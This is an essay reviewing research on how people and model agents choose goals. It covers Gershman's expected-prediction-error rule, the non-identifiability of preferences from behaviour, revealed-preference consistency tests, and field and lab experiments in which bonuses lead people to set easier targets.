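*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes two of the experiments in which Chu and Schulz (2023) studied how freely four- and five-year-olds choose their goals. In one, the researchers attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that a child had to jump. When they told children to fetch a pencil, most took a low one. When they suggested that the children play a game to get the pencil, the children tended to jump for a high one.

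In the other experiment, a box of stickers stood on the floor at the end of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. All the children told to get the stickers walked straight across the spiral to the box, while most of those told to play followed the spiral.

The children who played knew how to get a pencil or a sticker, but they had taken on a different goal, such as getting the pencil by jumping, and jumping is an efficient way to do that. Chu and Schulz, with Joshua Tenenbaum, call this *conditional rationality*, the efficient pursuit of a goal that may be arbitrary. Gershman finds adult examples in the *Guinness Book of World Records*, including a man who had visited 46,495 pubs.

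These experiments show why it is risky to infer from efficient behaviour that someone is maximising something, as economists and psychologists often do. A child can choose the shortest route to each of her goals without choosing the goals themselves efficiently.

The children's behaviour has other possible explanations, though. Jumping is fun, so they may have been choosing the option with the most reward after all. Gershman himself suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable results because these teach them more about what they can do. The children may also have inferred from the word "game" that the adult was hoping for something more interesting than a short walk, in which case Byrnes could say that they wanted approval. An experimenter could rule out approval by leaving the room and watching what the children did alone. Fun is harder to rule out, because the main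 sign that a child finds something fun is that she chooses to do it.

### Why some reward fits any behaviour

This problem extends beyond children. If we can explain jumping by fun, stubbornness by the effort of thinking, and an early sale by the drawbacks of waiting, then it is hard to imagine behaviour we couldn't explain as maximising some reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general the problem is.

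Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. So even an observer who could predict everything a person would ever do could not work out what she wants from her behaviour alone.

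Take the woman who eats at the same pizzeria with her friends every Friday. The natural explanation is that she likes her friends and plans fairly well. But her behaviour also fits these two degenerate pairs:

- Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and her planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She is then perfectly rational, and nothing she does can be a mistake.
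- Her reward function gives 0 to everything, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. She then wants nothing at all, and her Fridays are a fixed routine.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. Both degenerate pairs consist of little more than that description, with a few extra instructions such as "give 1 for doing this", so they are about as simple as any fitting pair could be.

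The natural explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify all her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that this makes it more complex, and their argument is qualitative. They have a firmer argument about pairs with the opposite reward. Suppose we put a minus sign in front of the woman's reward function, so that she dislikes her friends, and another in front of her planner, so that it always does the opposite of what she wants. The two signs cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. The new pair is almost exactly as simple as the old one, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether she loves her friends or hates them and has dinner with them by mistake.

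This matters to anyone who tries to infer preferences from behaviour. Economists treat what people buy as evidence of what they want, and some computer scientists want machines to learn human goals by watching people, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose a man on a diet eats a doughnut every afternoon. A machine built to treat him as rational would buy him more doughnuts, while one built to treat him as weak-willed would hide them. Watching him for longer would not show which assumption is right. If the machine assumed nothing about how rational he is, any policy it followed would, under some possible set of preferences, cause him at least half the greatest possible loss.

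People can judge what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, such as that someone who regrets a choice probably made a mistake. No one can derive these assumptions from observation alone. Brain recordings might help, because the theorem concerns only behaviour, but researchers would still have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting.

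If any behaviour fits some reward, then the claim that people maximise reward is empty unless it specifies what the reward is or how people pursue it. For the same reason, satisficing, stubbornness and habit can't prove that people maximise nothing. They can only count against particular claims about what people maximise and how well they do it.

### A test that people can fail

One way to give the claim content is to require that people maximise the same quantity from one choice to the next. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about people who repeatedly divide a budget between goods while prices change. If a woman buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. These comparisons can form a chain from a first bundle, through others, to a last one. The theorem is that her choices maximise some fixed utility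 function, on which more is always better, if and only if she never buys the last bundle in such a chain when the first would have cost less.

Suppose she buys 2 slices of pizza and 4 cups of soup in the first week, and 4 slices and 2 cups in the second.

| | Week 1: pizza £1, soup £2 | Week 2: pizza £2, soup £1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 slices and 4 cups | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| 4 slices and 2 cups | £8 | £10 (bought) |

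In the first week she could have had the second bundle and kept £2 for extra pizza, so she must like the first bundle better. In the second week she could have had the first bundle and kept £2, so she must like the second bundle better. No fixed utility function in which more is better can produce both choices.

Economists measure how serious such a failure is by shrinking the budgets until the contradiction disappears. If they multiply each £10 budget by 0.8, she has £8 to spend, exactly what the other bundle costs. She would then have nothing left over for extras, so she could be indifferent between the two bundles. Her consistency index is therefore 0.8, while someone who never contradicts herself scores 1. Roughly, she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

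Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave a test of this kind to nearly 1,200 Dutch adults and published the results in 2014 as *Who Is (More) Rational?* Each person divided money between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average index was about 0.88, compared with about two thirds for simulated people who chose at random. Scores varied widely, and people with higher scores tended to have more household wealth, even after the researchers adjusted for income and education.

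Most of these people were therefore much more consistent than chance, but not perfect maximisers of any fixed quantity. This result counts against the view that choices about money have no stable aim, though it covers only one kind of choice made in a short time. Nobody has run the same 25-budget test on pursuits such as friendship and mathematics. A longer test would also have to allow for changing needs and tastes, since someone who tired of soup by the second week would fail without being inconsistent. But if every failure can be put down to a change of taste, nobody can fail the test, and it is as empty as the claim it was meant to replace.

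Passing the test doesn't prove that someone chooses by maximising anything, either. A man who put the same amount into both accounts every time would score a perfect 1. His choices fit a utility function that depends only on the smaller of the two amounts, but he might have split them equally because it was easy and the result was good enough.

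## Why choosing goals by their reward favours easy ones

If people choose goals for the reward of reaching them, they should choose easy ones. A swimmer, for example, would keep choosing to touch the side of the pool. Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, sets out this problem mathematically and proposes a solution.

### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

In Gershman's model, a goal is a state the agent is trying to reach. The reward is 1 in that state and 0 in every other state. A woman whose goal is to finish a jigsaw gets a reward of 1 when she finishes it.

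The agent makes decisions at two levels. At the lower level it has a goal and looks for the best way to reach it, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. At the upper level it chooses that goal, which determines what counts as reward at the lower level. It chooses by scoring goals with what Gershman calls a *subjective function*. The function is subjective because it can depend on the agent's own state, such as what it expects or can already do, so a beginner and an expert might score the same jigsaw differently.

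Gershman accepts that one could describe all this as a single, larger problem in which the agent's goals are part of the state. Keeping the levels separate saves effort, because an agent with a fixed goal can ignore everything that is irrelevant to that goal. But the agent may also keep pursuing a bad goal, as stubborn people do.

Gershman points out that an agent scoring goals by their value, the discounted reward they would bring, would repeatedly choose the nearest goal it could achieve.

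### Why the nearest goal wins

Suppose the woman has three jigsaws, which take her 1, 5 and 20 evenings. Finishing any of them brings a reward of 1, and she can then break it up and start again. Her discount factor, γ, is 0.9 per evening. Gershman counts the present as step zero, so a reward one evening away is worth 0.9. If a jigsaw takes n evenings and she does it over and over again, its value is:

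γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + γ³ⁿ + … = γⁿ / (1 − γⁿ)

For the smallest jigsaw this comes to 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| Jigsaw | Value if she finishes it once | Value if she repeats it for ever | Reward per finish needed to match the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 evening | 0.90 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 evenings | 0.59 | 1.44 | about 6 |
| 20 evenings | 0.12 | 0.14 | about 65 |

The largest jigsaw would have to give roughly 65 times as much reward as the smallest to be worth choosing. Part of this gap comes from her impatience. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would need to give only about 22 times as much. Even without discounting, it would need to give 20 times as much, because she could finish the smallest jigsaw 20 times in the time the largest takes.

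Harder goals may bring more reward. If the reward for finishing rose in proportion to the number of evenings, the largest jigsaw would bring a reward of 20, but its value would still be only about 2.8. The result changes if reward arrives along the way, as Juechems and Summerfield propose. If every evening's progress on any of the jigsaws brought a reward of 1, she would have no reason to prefer the smallest.

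The prediction also depends on easy goals not running out. If she could finish each jigsaw only once, she would start with the smallest and work up to the largest, which is a sensible way to learn. But people who invent their own goals can always make up another easy one. She could do the smallest jigsaw with her left hand, and then again starting from the middle. So the prediction applies to people who choose goals only for the reward of reaching them, get about the same reward from each, and can always repeat an easy goal or replace it with another.

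### Choosing goals for pleasant surprises

Gershman's solution is to score goals by *expected prediction error*, which measures how much better than expected the pursuit of a goal is likely to go. Let V be the value that the goal will really bring, given how the agent pursues it, and let V̂ be the agent's present estimate of that value. The score, U, adds up the discounted prediction errors that the agent will meet on the way:

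U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V − V̂

The sum reduces to V − V̂ because it *telescopes*, meaning that its middle terms cancel. For example, at the start of a jigsaw that takes two evenings, the woman estimates its value at 0.2. She estimates the value of a half-done jigsaw at 0.5 and a finished one at 1. Each prediction error is the reward at that stage, plus 0.9 times her estimate for the next stage, minus her estimate for the current one.

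| Stage | Prediction error | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half done | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Finished | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The discounted errors add up to 0.61, which is the true value of a reward two evenings away (0.9² = 0.81) minus her first estimate of 0.2. Her estimate for the half-done jigsaw doesn't affect the total, because the first error adds 0.9 × 0.5 and the second, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. If that estimate had been 0.3, the discounted errors would have been 0.07 and 0.54, which also add up to 0.61.

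The cancellation works only if her estimates stay the same. Suppose she raised her estimate for the half-done jigsaw from 0.5 to 0.7 after the first evening. The second error would then be 0.2, or 0.18 after discounting, and the total would be 0.43. Prediction errors normally change estimates, so Gershman has to assume that the agent freezes V̂ while it calculates the errors, or changes it only slowly.

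Now suppose she can finish each jigsaw only once, and one is impossible because half the pieces are missing. She has mastered the one-evening jigsaw and knows exactly what it is worth. She has half learned the five-evening one and would finish it on time, but she doesn't expect much from it.

| Jigsaw | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered, 1 evening | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Half learned, 5 evenings | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
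| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses the half-learned jigsaw. As she gets better at it, V̂ rises towards 0.59 and U falls towards 0, so she moves on. If she had wrongly estimated the impossible jigsaw's value at 0.3, its score would be −0.3, and she would do better to leave it alone.

It is unclear how she could know any of this. If she knew that the five-evening jigsaw was worth 0.59, her estimate would already be 0.59 and she would expect no surprise. Gershman says that the agent must anticipate which goals will go better than expected, and he cites an algorithm that keeps a separate estimate of the errors each action tends to produce. A person might similarly have noticed that jigsaws usually go better than she expects. But a perfectly consistent thinker would use that knowledge to correct her expectations, and would then expect no surprises. The theory therefore fits people whose expectations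 lag behind what they know about themselves, which probably includes most people.

### When the easy goal wins again

Someone with nothing left to learn may still prefer some goals to others, so Gershman also considers a mixed score. The weight α, which here has nothing to do with the learning rate, sets how much value counts:

score = αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

The mastered jigsaw now scores 0.9α, and the half-learned one scores 0.39 + 0.2α. If α is 0.3, the scores are 0.27 and 0.45, so she still chooses the harder jigsaw. If α is 0.8, they are 0.72 and 0.55, and she goes back to the easy one. The scores are equal when α is about 0.56.

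If she can repeat the jigsaws, she chooses the easy one at much lower values of α. The easy jigsaw then has a value of 9, and the five-evening jigsaw has a value of 1.44. If she underestimates the harder jigsaw by the same proportion as before, she chooses the easy one whenever α is above about 0.11.

If α is above zero, so that value has any weight, she eventually goes back to the easy jigsaw. Once she has mastered the five-evening jigsaw, it scores 0.59α and the easy one scores 0.9α, which is higher for every α above zero. Under the mixed rule, she therefore chooses harder goals only while she still has something to learn from them. If α is exactly zero, she has no reason to go back to the easy jigsaw, but a person who had mastered every goal would have no reason to choose any of them.

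### Could she profit by keeping her expectations low?

An agent that chooses its own rewards might cheat by finding everything rewarding. Gershman argues that his rule is hard to game in this way, because the agent would learn to expect reward everywhere and U would fall to zero. The agent might instead learn slowly, so that good outcomes kept surprising it. Gershman responds that this would reduce value, presumably because an agent with poor estimates makes poor decisions.

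That answer is convincing for hard goals but not for easy ones. Suppose the woman persuades herself every evening that she will fail at the smallest jigsaw, which keeps V̂ at 0. She finishes it anyway, because she doesn't need an accurate forecast to fit a few pieces together. V stays at 0.9, so U is 0.9 every time, well above the 0.39 she could get from the half-learned jigsaw. Mixing in some value doesn't remove the temptation, because lowering V̂ while V stays the same raises the score V − (1 − α)V̂ for any α below 1.

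Slow learning also brings more reward. Suppose her estimate for the smallest jigsaw starts at 0 and each success closes half the gap between the estimate and the truth. Her surprises will be 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 and so on, which add up to 1.8. If each success closes only a tenth of the gap, they add up to 9, which is five times as much surprise from the same easy jigsaw.

Agents don't usually choose their expectations, which prevents this. If every pleasant surprise automatically raises V̂, her pessimism will wear off whether she likes it or not. The protection comes from a learning process she can't control. If she could control it, Gershman's formula would not stop her. People seem to have some control, since a student can walk out of every exam insisting she has failed, although her brain may go on expecting a pass. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and that this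 may determine how prone they are to deceive themselves.

The rule also gives people a reason to protect flattering beliefs. Suppose a man estimates the value of writing a novel at 0.8 when it is really 0.3. Starting the novel would score −0.5, so he scores better by never starting. Gershman counts this in the theory's favour, because people do avoid unwelcome information. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. This may be good evidence that people work this way, but an agent following the rule can keep a false belief for years by not testing it.

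### Learning progress

A rival theory is that people choose the goals at which they are improving fastest. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) defines *learning progress* as the rate at which performance changes over time. If the woman's success rate at five-evening jigsaws rises from 20 to 50 per cent over ten attempts, her learning progress is 3 percentage points per attempt. It is zero for the jigsaw she has mastered and for the impossible one, so she chooses the five-evening jigsaw, as she does under Gershman's rule.

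Computer scientists have used learning progress to help artificial agents choose what to practise. Some programs measure this progress by how fast their prediction errors shrink. Such a program soon stops observing a series of dice rolls, which it can never learn to predict, whereas one that simply looked for large errors might continue indefinitely.

This version of learning progress differs from expected prediction error when a goal turns out to be worth less than predicted. If the would-be novelist starts writing, he will learn that the project is worth 0.3 and not 0.8. His predictions will improve, so learning progress gives him a reason to start, whereas Gershman's rule gives him a reason not to. Gershman considers this an advantage, because an agent that valued every kind of surprise might spend a lot of time in unpleasant situations. But it is a disadvantage for anyone who needs to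 find out what a project is actually worth.

Learning progress also doesn't easily explain why people persist with goals that bring no visible improvement until the end. Molinaro and colleagues give the example of someone opening a combination lock by trial and error. Every attempt fails until the last, so her performance stays at zero, yet each failure rules out a combination. The researchers propose that people also track *latent* learning progress, inferred from what they know about the problem. If the lock has 100 combinations and she has tried 40, she knows only 60 remain. This could help explain how a mathematician keeps working on Goldbach's conjecture for years, but only if she can tell how many approaches are left, which she usually can't with an unsolved problem.

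An agent can also cheat when its reward is learning progress. A swimmer who cared only about improving could swim slowly on Monday to make sure of doing better on Friday.

### Getting used to success

Gershman links his theory to *hedonic adaptation*, people's tendency to get used to good things. A 1978 study found that lottery winners were generally no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. People also enjoy a food less as they keep eating it. Gershman takes these findings as a sign that reaching a goal removes its appeal. But someone may tire of a food because her body needs less of it, as the theory of set points implies. And a lottery winner who no longer enjoys her money may still want to keep it.

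Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people would get used to good things at all. They gave simulated agents a reward made up of three parts:

reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward the task itself provides, such as 1 for being where the food is. Q is the value the agent already expects from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level, like the one in Simon's theory. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

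In one small world, the agent could stay beside the food indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent rewarded only for the food came to value that place at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent rewarded only for beating an aspiration level of 0.95 gained 0.05 at each step, so it valued the place at 5. When the reward compared the food with both the agent's expectations and its aspiration level, the value settled at about 1.04, the solution of Q = (1 − Q) + 0.05 + 0.99Q.

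A low estimate of a place's value helps an agent when the food moves. The agent that valued the place at 100 stayed long after the food had gone because its estimate took so long to fall. The agent that valued it at 1.04 soon lowered its estimate enough to look elsewhere. On a larger grid, where the food moved every 1,250 steps, agents rewarded only for food collected an average reward of 840 over 5,000 steps. Agents whose reward also depended on their expectations and aspirations collected an average of 2,846.

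This explains why success might stop feeling good, but it doesn't solve the problem of easy goals. The agent that valued the food at 1.04 had largely got used to it, but still stayed there until the food moved, because everywhere else seemed worse. Gershman's agent, by contrast, leaves a goal once it has mastered it, even if the goal still brings reward. A high aspiration level could push the woman away from her smallest jigsaw by making a reward of 1 disappoint her, but she would choose a larger one only if she expected it to bring more reward.

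Low expectations cause trouble in this model too. Dubey and colleagues describe an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1, which gets a reward of 0.1 just for standing in an empty place and will probably never find the food. If these rewards measure happiness, the best-performing agents were not the happiest, and were usually a little unhappy. But the simulations can't show whether an agent would choose to deceive itself, because the researchers set the aspiration level and the three weights, and each agent's expectations followed automatically from its experience.

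### Do people enjoy prediction errors?

Both Gershman's theory and the habituation model would be more plausible if people's feelings followed prediction errors. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 26 people while each made 150 choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. After every two or three choices, people rated how happy they were. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

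The ratings depended on the certain sums people had recently accepted, the expected payoff of the gambles they had chosen, and the prediction errors when they learned the results. All three raised happiness, and a pound of prediction error raised it more than a pound of expected payoff. The effects faded quickly, so that for a typical person £1 won five trials ago had only 8 per cent of the effect of £1 won just now. Winning nothing made people happier if they might have lost £2, but less happy if they might have won £2.

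Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones for points. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

These findings also imply that low expectations make people happier overall. A high expectation makes people happier while they wait, but it reduces their happiness by more when the result arrives. Rutledge and colleagues calculate that passengers would on average feel better about a one-hour flight delay if the airline had first told them there was a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour one. The woman who expects to fail at her jigsaw would therefore gain some happiness, but she would also have a gloomier evening, which Gershman's formula leaves out.

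These feelings may depend less on money than on success. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked 75 people to bet on one of two racing cars. They had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win, while the prize for each car varied at random. Their happiness depended more on how surprising it was to win or lose than on how surprising the amount was. This fits Gershman's model, in which reaching any goal brings a reward of 1. It fits an explanation based on learning progress about equally well, because people learned which car to choose from surprises about winning, not from surprises about the amount.

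People don't always enjoy surprises, though. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes studies of perception in which people felt better when they predicted correctly. It explains that gambling tasks differ because a positive prediction error in them means an unexpected reward.

Even if pleasant surprises feel good, people may not choose their goals to get them. Someone can enjoy an unexpected compliment at a party without having gone there for it. Gershman also cites evidence that people prefer wages that rise over time, even when this lowers their total income. But an employee who has agreed to a schedule of pay rises already expects them, so the rises should cause no prediction error.

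No one has yet published a quantitative test of whether expected prediction error predicts the goals people choose, and Gershman leaves this to future experiments. Molinaro and colleagues fit several models to people's choices of goals, including models based on performance and on both kinds of learning progress, but none based on expected prediction error. A good test would include a goal that people overestimate, which they would avoid under Gershman's rule even though they would learn from trying it. It would also include an easy goal that they had already mastered and could repeat for the same reward, to see how many went back to it.

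## Whether people choose easier goals when reaching them pays

Gershman's argument implies that people who choose goals only for the reward of reaching them will keep going back to easy ones. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have let people choose their own puzzles, sales targets, exam grades and step counts. Most wanted to know how to motivate pupils or employees, and they often paid people for reaching their goals. These payments make the results harder to interpret because they change which goal is best to choose.

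### What a bonus does to the best goal

Suppose a woman sets herself a goal g between 0 and 100, and her chance of reaching it is 1 − g/100. If her employer pays a flat £10 for reaching any goal she sets, she can expect 10 × (1 − g/100) pounds, which is highest when g is 0. If the employer instead pays 20p per unit of the goal if she reaches it, she can expect 0.2g × (1 − g/100) pounds. This is highest when g is 50, because above that point her chance of success falls too fast for the larger bonus to compensate.

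| Goal | Chance of reaching it | Expected payment, flat £10 bonus | Expected payment, 20p per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | £9 | £1.80 |
| 30 | 70% | £7 | £4.20 |
| 50 | 50% | £5 | £5.00 |
| 70 | 30% | £3 | £4.20 |
| 90 | 10% | £1 | £1.80 |

Low goals under a flat bonus are therefore what a maximiser of money would choose. They don't show that payment has spoiled anyone's taste for a challenge. Suppose the woman also enjoys reaching difficult goals, and the enjoyment is worth 20p to her for each unit of difficulty. Without any payment she would choose a goal of 50, for the same reason as before. If her employer then adds a flat bonus of £10, her expected total becomes (0.2g + 10)(1 − g/100), which is highest when g is 25. She halves her goal although she likes a challenge as much as ever. For a flat bonus B and an enjoyment of h per unit of difficulty, her best goal is:

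g = 50 − B/(2h)

If the formula gives a negative number, she should choose 0. We learn more from people who turn down the easy goal when a flat bonus makes it pay the most, because something other than money must be influencing them.

### Easier anagrams, easier targets

In 1978 the psychologist Susan Harter published an experiment in which sixth-graders chose between anagrams of different difficulty. Some thought they were playing a game, while others expected letter grades. The children working for grades chose easier anagrams, took less pleasure in solving them and talked more about being anxious. Two years earlier, Zur Shapira had found that students who would earn money for solving a puzzle chose easier puzzles than those who would earn nothing.

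A grade or payment that depends only on success works like a flat bonus, so the children and students who chose easy problems made a sensible choice. All four positions on reward can accept this, since someone who doesn't pursue reward as such may still want money or a good grade. The unpaid groups could also have had easy successes but preferred harder problems, which counts against the idea that every success is equally rewarding and that people choose the easiest one.

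Many later experiments have no unpaid group. In *The Effects of Reward Type on Employee Goal Setting*, Presslee, Vance and Webb studied 570 people who collected credit card debts at five call centres of a large American company. Each employee chose one of three monthly targets for getting customers to promise electronic payments. The targets were 5, 10 and 25 per cent above a baseline, and reaching them earned rewards worth $100, $350 and $1,000 respectively. Employees at two of the centres received cash, and those at the other three received points to exchange for goods of the same retail value.

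Of the employees offered points, 42 per cent chose the easiest target and 20 per cent the hardest, compared with 17 and 36 per cent of those offered cash. Presslee and colleagues explain this by *mental accounting*, in which people treat money from different sources as belonging to separate accounts. A missed cash bonus is small compared with a year's salary, but a missed television may be most of what is in the "prizes" account, so people choose a target they are more likely to reach. In a questionnaire, employees offered points reported thinking of the reward as more separate from their other income than those offered cash did.

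Another, simpler explanation is that most people would rather have $1,000 than $1,000 worth of goods from a catalogue, so the hardest target may not have seemed worth the extra effort when the reward was goods. The company also chose which centres got which reward, so an unnoticed difference between centres could have affected the choices. The study shows that people choose easier goals for one kind of payment than for another, but not whether either kind made them less ambitious than they would have been without it.

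Meng (2019), in *Self-Rewards and Cash (Dis)Incentives*, found that cash had the opposite effect. In one of her experiments, 178 people imagined joining an exercise programme and chose between a small reward for walking 30,000 steps a week and one twice as large for walking 75,000. When the rewards were $5 and $10 in cash, 56 per cent chose the easier goal, compared with 36 per cent when they were gifts of the same value.

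In another experiment, Meng asked 163 people to set their own weekly step goal in a programme that offered either $5 or a gift worth $5 for reaching it. The reward was the same for any goal, so the easiest way to earn it was to set a goal of one step. Most people set much harder goals. The average was 23,496 steps for cash and 34,534 for gifts, and only 16 per cent of the cash group and 5 per cent of the gift group set a goal below 1,000.

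This is limited evidence against the view that people simply maximise what they are offered. A goal of 23,496 steps a week is about 3,400 a day, which many people walk without trying, so participants may have named a goal that sounded respectable and that they expected to reach anyway. The programme was also imaginary, so nobody had to walk further or go without $5.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether cash makes people choose easier goals, but their pay scales were very different. At the call centres, the hardest target paid ten times as much as the easiest, so an employee who cared only about her expected bonus should have chosen it over the easiest if she was more than a tenth as likely to reach it. In Meng's first experiment, the harder goal paid twice as much for two and a half times as many steps, and in the second, a harder goal paid no more. Perhaps cash makes people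 attend more closely to which goal pays best, which would lead them to hard goals at the call centres and easy goals in Meng's experiments. An experiment could test this by combining both kinds of reward with both kinds of pay scale.

### When a paid goal becomes a bet

When a bonus depends on reaching a self-set goal, a cautious person may set the goal lower than what she hopes to achieve, so that she is less likely to miss the bonus. Goerg and Kube (2013) showed this in *Goals (th)at Work?* with 105 people they hired to help rearrange a library in Germany. Each person spent three hours alone finding books from a list, unaware that the job was part of an experiment. Everyone received €22 plus an amount that depended on the books they found.

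| Group | Workers | Extra payment | Average goal | Average books found | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 25 | €0.10 per book | none | 102 | – |
| Own goal, no bonus | 25 | €0.10 per book | 144 | 117 | 32% |
| Own goal, with bonus | 25 | €0.10 × goal, if reached | 102 | 116 | 64% |
| Goal of 100 | 15 | €10, if reached | 100 | 112 | 80% |
| Goal of 50 | 15 | €5, if reached | 50 | 92 | 100% |

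People who would lose their bonus if they missed their goal set goals about 42 books lower than people who had no bonus at risk, but the two groups found almost the same number of books. Setting a lower goal was reasonable, because a worker who is sure of finding 90 books and has a 75 per cent chance of finding 110 can expect €9 from a goal of 90 but only €8.25 from a goal of 110.

The average goal of 144 is more of a problem for the prediction that people choose easy goals. Two thirds of these workers missed their goal, though they could have had the satisfaction of reaching it by naming a lower number, without losing anything. However, Goerg and Kube had first asked them how many books they expected to find, and only then called the answer their personal goal. The workers may therefore have set high goals because they overestimated how fast they could work, not because they like difficult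 goals.

People in the group with a goal of 50 earned nothing for any book after the fiftieth, yet every one of them found at least 73. The bonus for reaching the goal doesn't explain why they kept working. They may have felt that they owed the library three hours' work in return for the €22, or they may have been bored. People in the group that chose its own goals for a bonus also kept working after reaching them, but they took longer over each book.

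Rezaei, Sonnabend and Westbrock (2025), in *Overconfidence and Goal-Setting*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,729 first-year students at a Dutch and an Austrian university. Shortly before an exam, they asked one group to choose a target grade from seven options between 60 and 90 per cent. A second group chose from the same options but earned lottery tickets for reaching their target, and a third group set no target. Students earned 14 tickets for reaching the lowest target and 30 for the highest, and each ticket slightly raised their chance of winning €100. The scheme was worth about €2 to the average student.

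Students set their targets an average of 5.4 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when they could win tickets. Higher targets brought more tickets, but for most students the increase was too small to make up for the lower chance of reaching them. For example, a student with a 60 per cent chance of reaching the lowest target, worth 14 tickets, and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 80, worth 23, would expect 8.4 tickets (14 × 0.6) from the lowest target and 4.6 (23 × 0.2) from the higher one.

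Rezaei and colleagues report that students didn't all drop to the lowest option, and that they spent 22 seconds longer on the question when tickets were at stake. But the published averages are hard to reconcile with the menu of targets. The group without tickets had an average target of 66.1, so a drop of 5.4 puts the average with tickets at 60.7, barely above the lowest option. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

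More than 60 per cent of the students without tickets missed their targets. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that an ambitious target is pleasant in itself, because it lets people think well of their ability. In their model, a student who doesn't foresee her lack of self-control chooses a moderate target over an ambitious one only if the reward for reaching it, discounted for the delay, outweighs this boost to her self-image. That would explain why a prize worth only €2 changed people's choices. Students with tickets scored 1.8 points higher in the exam than students who had set no target. They also scored 1.2 points higher than those with unrewarded targets, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

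This explanation fits the view that people maximise reward, because it adds a reward for setting a goal to the reward for reaching it. It also makes the prediction about easy goals much weaker, since a difficult goal can bring a reward as soon as the student sets it, even if the student never reaches it. Byrnes could offer a version based on approval, since the students wrote their names on the questionnaires and some may have wanted to impress whoever read them.

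Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström (2025), in *Performance Incentives in Education*, offered 425 economics students at Lund University in Sweden a choice between two bonuses. One paid SEK 2,000, about $220 at the time, for a grade of C or better. The other paid SEK 4,000, but only for an A. The students knew that their choice had a 30 per cent chance of taking effect, and that otherwise a lottery would assign them one of the two bonuses or neither.

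Overall, 86 per cent of the students chose the bonus for a C. On average, they estimated an 80 per cent chance of getting a C if given that goal, and a 45 per cent chance of getting an A if given the other. Based on those estimates, the bonus for an A had a slightly higher expected value, at SEK 1,784 against SEK 1,593. Even among the students whose estimates most favoured the A, about a third chose the C.

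This looks like satisficing, because most students took a good enough bonus over one that seemed slightly better. But students who said they were more willing to take risks chose the bonus for an A more often, so many of the others may have preferred the safer bet. The students were also far too optimistic about their grades. Among those who sat the exam, only 5 per cent got an A and 44 per cent got at least a C. At those rates, the bonus for a C would have been the better choice, worth SEK 880 on average compared with SEK 200 for an A.

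The bonus students chose also didn't always match the grade they were aiming for. In the same survey, 40 per cent of those who said they were aiming for an A chose the bonus for a C. They could take the safer bonus and keep trying for an A, so someone who saw only their choice of bonus would underestimate their ambition.

Unexpectedly, students with any bonus scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on the exam than students with none, and those given the bonus for an A by the lottery scored 0.30 lower. Yet the bonus for an A made students more than 50 percentage points more likely to say they were aiming for an A. The negative effect was largest among students who had done less well in the previous course. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that an out-of-reach target may have replaced one that had been helping them work. Students who received the bonus they had chosen also did somewhat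 worse than those with none, but that result is less certain.

A grade is risky to promise because it depends partly on luck and on the examiner. In *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (2020), Damon Clark and colleagues compared grade goals with task goals in two experiments with about 4,000 students. Students who set goals for how many practice exams to take completed more of them, and there was weaker evidence that they did better in the course. Goals for the final grade had little effect. These results concern the effects of goals once people have them, but they suggest that tasks are a fairer test of whether people choose easy goals. People can control how many practice exams they complete, so someone who only wanted to succeed could set a goal of one.

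### What people choose to learn when nothing is at stake

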